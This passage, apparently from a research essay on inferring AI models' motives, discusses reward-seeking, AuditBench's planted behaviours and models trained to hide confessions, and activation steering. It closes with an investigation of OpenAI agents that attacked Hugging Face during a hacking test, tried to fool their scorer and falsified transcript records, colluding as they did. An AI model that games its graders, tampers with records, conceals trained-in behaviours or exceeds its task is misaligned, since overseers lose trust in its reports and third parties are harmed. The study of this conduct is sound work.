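Asking the model about its motive doesn't help much either. Almost any question that touched on reward led it to reason at length about what the questioner was really after, and then about what the questioner wanted it to think he was after. Such reasoning supports nearly any interpretation. The test therefore shows a growing bias towards acting on what seems to be rewarded, which agrees with the grader gap that Højmark and colleagues measured by other means, but it doesn't distinguish between the last two of Turner's readings.

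To protect some other aim through training, a model would at least have to think about what training does to it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, an October 2026 study from Apollo Research, reports such thoughts. A model that considers this has one of the beliefs it would need in order to seek reward as a means to another aim. But a model can consider a consequence without acting to bring it about or prevent it. It would help to know whether GLM-5.3 acts differently when it believes that training won't change it.

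### Varying what the system stands to gain

Changing a model's incentives can help distinguish between its possible motives without relying on what the model writes. A model may treat another AI system well because it gives some weight to what happens to that system, or because it expects to benefit from being seen to do so. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) compares a baseline with one setting in which the model's actions are public and another in which the evaluation is repeated. A model that cooperates for the sake of its reputation should cooperate more when its actions are public.

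GLM 5.3 acted as if it gave some weight to preventing the other system from being discontinued, whichever system that was, and did so at roughly the same rate whether or not its actions were public. This looks like concern for the other system. But when it handed out credits and chose who got the more attractive tasks, it was more generous in public to models unlike itself. The study concludes that the model has a basic regard for others and reasons about its own advantage on top of that.

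GLM 5.3 cooperated less in the repeated setting, across all the tasks and all the systems it dealt with. People who expect to deal with each other again often cooperate because each can punish the other later. The drop counts against the idea that GLM 5.3 was cooperating to build a profitable relationship. A fixed regard for others doesn't predict a drop either, so something else must have affected its choices.

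Claude Fable 5.1 generally behaved the same whether or not its actions were public. It was more likely to discontinue counterparties labelled "video games", and this held when its actions were public and when the evaluation was repeated. If an incentive makes no difference, that is evidence against the motive it would have appealed to. It is weaker evidence for any particular alternative, since publicity would make no difference either to a model that followed a fixed rule about whom to discontinue or to one that chose based on the outcome. Distinguishing these two would require changing which act protects the other system and checking whether the model's choice changes with it.

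### Planting something to find

In all of these cases, nobody knows independently why the model acted as it did, so nobody can check how often an interpretation of its motives is correct. One remedy is to plant a tendency in a model and see whether an investigator can find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained each behaviour into some copies using conversations in which an assistant displayed it, and into others using documents about fictional tests in which it had appeared.

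At first, the copies often admitted to their behaviour when asked. So Sheshadri and colleagues collected conversations in which the copies had confessed, had another model rewrite the answers to remove the confessions, and trained the copies on the rewritten answers. In a stricter version, they also trained the copies away from the original confessions. They planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways and discouraged confession in two ways for each, which produced 56 models.

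After this fairly simple round of training, the models confessed much less but still showed the planted behaviours more strongly than the original Llama. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence if training has discouraged it from confessing, though a confession may well be accurate.

Even a model's confession may be less of a self-report than it seems. The models that had learned from documents confessed more readily than those that had learned from conversations, but the documents described the models' own behaviour, so the models could repeat those descriptions without noticing anything about themselves.

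The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a target at length and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right. They ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone.

The best tools had the target write something other than a normal reply, such as a continuation of raw text or the user's next message. A model that has learned to hide something as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else. With one prompt at a time, these methods did no better than conversation. When another model supplied a large and varied set of prompts, the success rate rose to 58.0% for continuing raw text and 53.2% for writing the user's message.

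The investigator also had tools for examining activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people can try to label. Another, an activation oracle, is a model that describes another model's activations in words. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, tools of this kind raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of target.

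The activations may have contained the information despite these figures. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool could surface good evidence, the investigator could fail to use it because it rarely used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A more skilled investigator might do better with the same tools.

The results are also about behaviours, and only indirectly about reasons. An investigator who reports that a model flatters its users is correct whether the model does so to win approval, to keep them talking or out of habit. The researchers didn't settle the motive when they planted the behaviour, because the flattery they trained the models on fits all three. A secret loyalty is closer to an aim, since one would expect it to lead to different behaviour as opportunities change. To test methods for finding motives,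 researchers would need pairs of models that behave alike in most situations, and some independent evidence that their aims differ.

### From an activation to a reason

Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activations that occurs whenever the coding system processes something about its grader. The pattern is active while the system writes the special case for the 3 kg parcel, though its written reasoning doesn't mention a grader. This would be good evidence that the system represents its grader at that moment, and the researcher couldn't have found it by reading the system's output. But the pattern might be active only because the task contains tests, and the system might have written the same special case even if the pattern had been inactive.

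The researcher can find out whether the pattern affects the model's behavior by changing it. In a method called steering, she records the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as some that suggest a test and some that suggest real use. She subtracts the average for the real-use prompts from the average for the test prompts to get a direction, then adds a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs. This should push the model towards treating the situation as a test, and subtracting the direction should do the opposite.

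Schoen and Nitishinskaya tried this with the late o3 checkpoint and the released o3, using contrasts between evaluation and deployment. Steering made the models behave better in some tests and worse in others, and in some cases adding the direction and subtracting it both eliminated the misaligned acts. The direction can't have worked there only by changing how strongly the model believed it was being tested, because adding and subtracting it would then have had opposite effects. Any large enough disturbance might have disrupted the behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya take this as a sign that the distinction between evaluation and deployment isn't the relevant one for this model, which fits with how it uses the two terms almost interchangeably.

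The researcher's label for a pattern is therefore only a hypothesis. If suppressing the pattern labelled as the grader made the special case disappear, we would know that thinking about the grader helped to cause it, but not whether the system wanted the grader's approval as a means or for its own sake. The thought might even have caused the act without being the system's reason for it, as with the climber whose grip loosened. To show that it was a reason, the researcher would need to see the pattern lead to different acts when different acts would win approval.

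### Why OpenAI's agents turned on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish why the agents attacked. They worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

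Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, although the more obvious explanation is that they wanted to steal the answers. To pass a task, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. Many of them had tasks that couldn't be done that way, and were confident of this, so they needed a way to fool the scorer.

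This argument is strong because it relies on the agents' circumstances as well as their words. The agents kept going after they had the flags, so by Ward and colleagues' test of intention, having the flags can't have been all they wanted.

As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were worried about, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. They acted on a false belief, and a scorer that existed only in their reasoning explains their behavior better than the real scorer does.

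It is harder to say why the agents wanted a passing score, or whether each wanted one for itself. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so that the others could learn from the results. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do this if it still had a chance of passing. But the agents who recruited volunteers looked for those with little time left, and one argued that the agent it was recruiting had nothing to lose because it had already seen a flag by illegitimate means. Some of the apparent self-sacrifice may therefore have come from agents that had little chance of passing anyway.

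Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought the research into cheating would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents who had been active on a shared message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. At least one agent refused, reasoning that another agent's actions were malicious, so the situation allowed more than one response.

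The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They couldn't read it all, so they gave much of the analysis to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. The results could depend heavily on how they asked the question. Using a classifier, they found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts, but earlier estimates were around 50% because they used looser criteria, which included some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

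Some of the agents had succeeded in tampering. About 7% of the transcripts contained a false record of a command or its result, though all the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. The agents did not seem to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. This makes the reasoning more believable, since they apparently weren't writing it for an audience. The investigators don't know why the agents were so open. One possibility they mention is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, so the agents may have learned that scorers don't look there. If so, different training could remove this openness, as training removed the confessions of the AuditBench models.

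The main limitation is that the investigators couldn't run the model mostly responsible, so they could read what it had written but couldn't test it in the same situation with a different belief. The most useful experiment would have been to tell the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If they had then submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone, it would be fairly certain that their belief about the scorer had motivated them. Telling an agent that it had already passed, while the others had not, would have shown whether it was working for its own score or for the others' scores.
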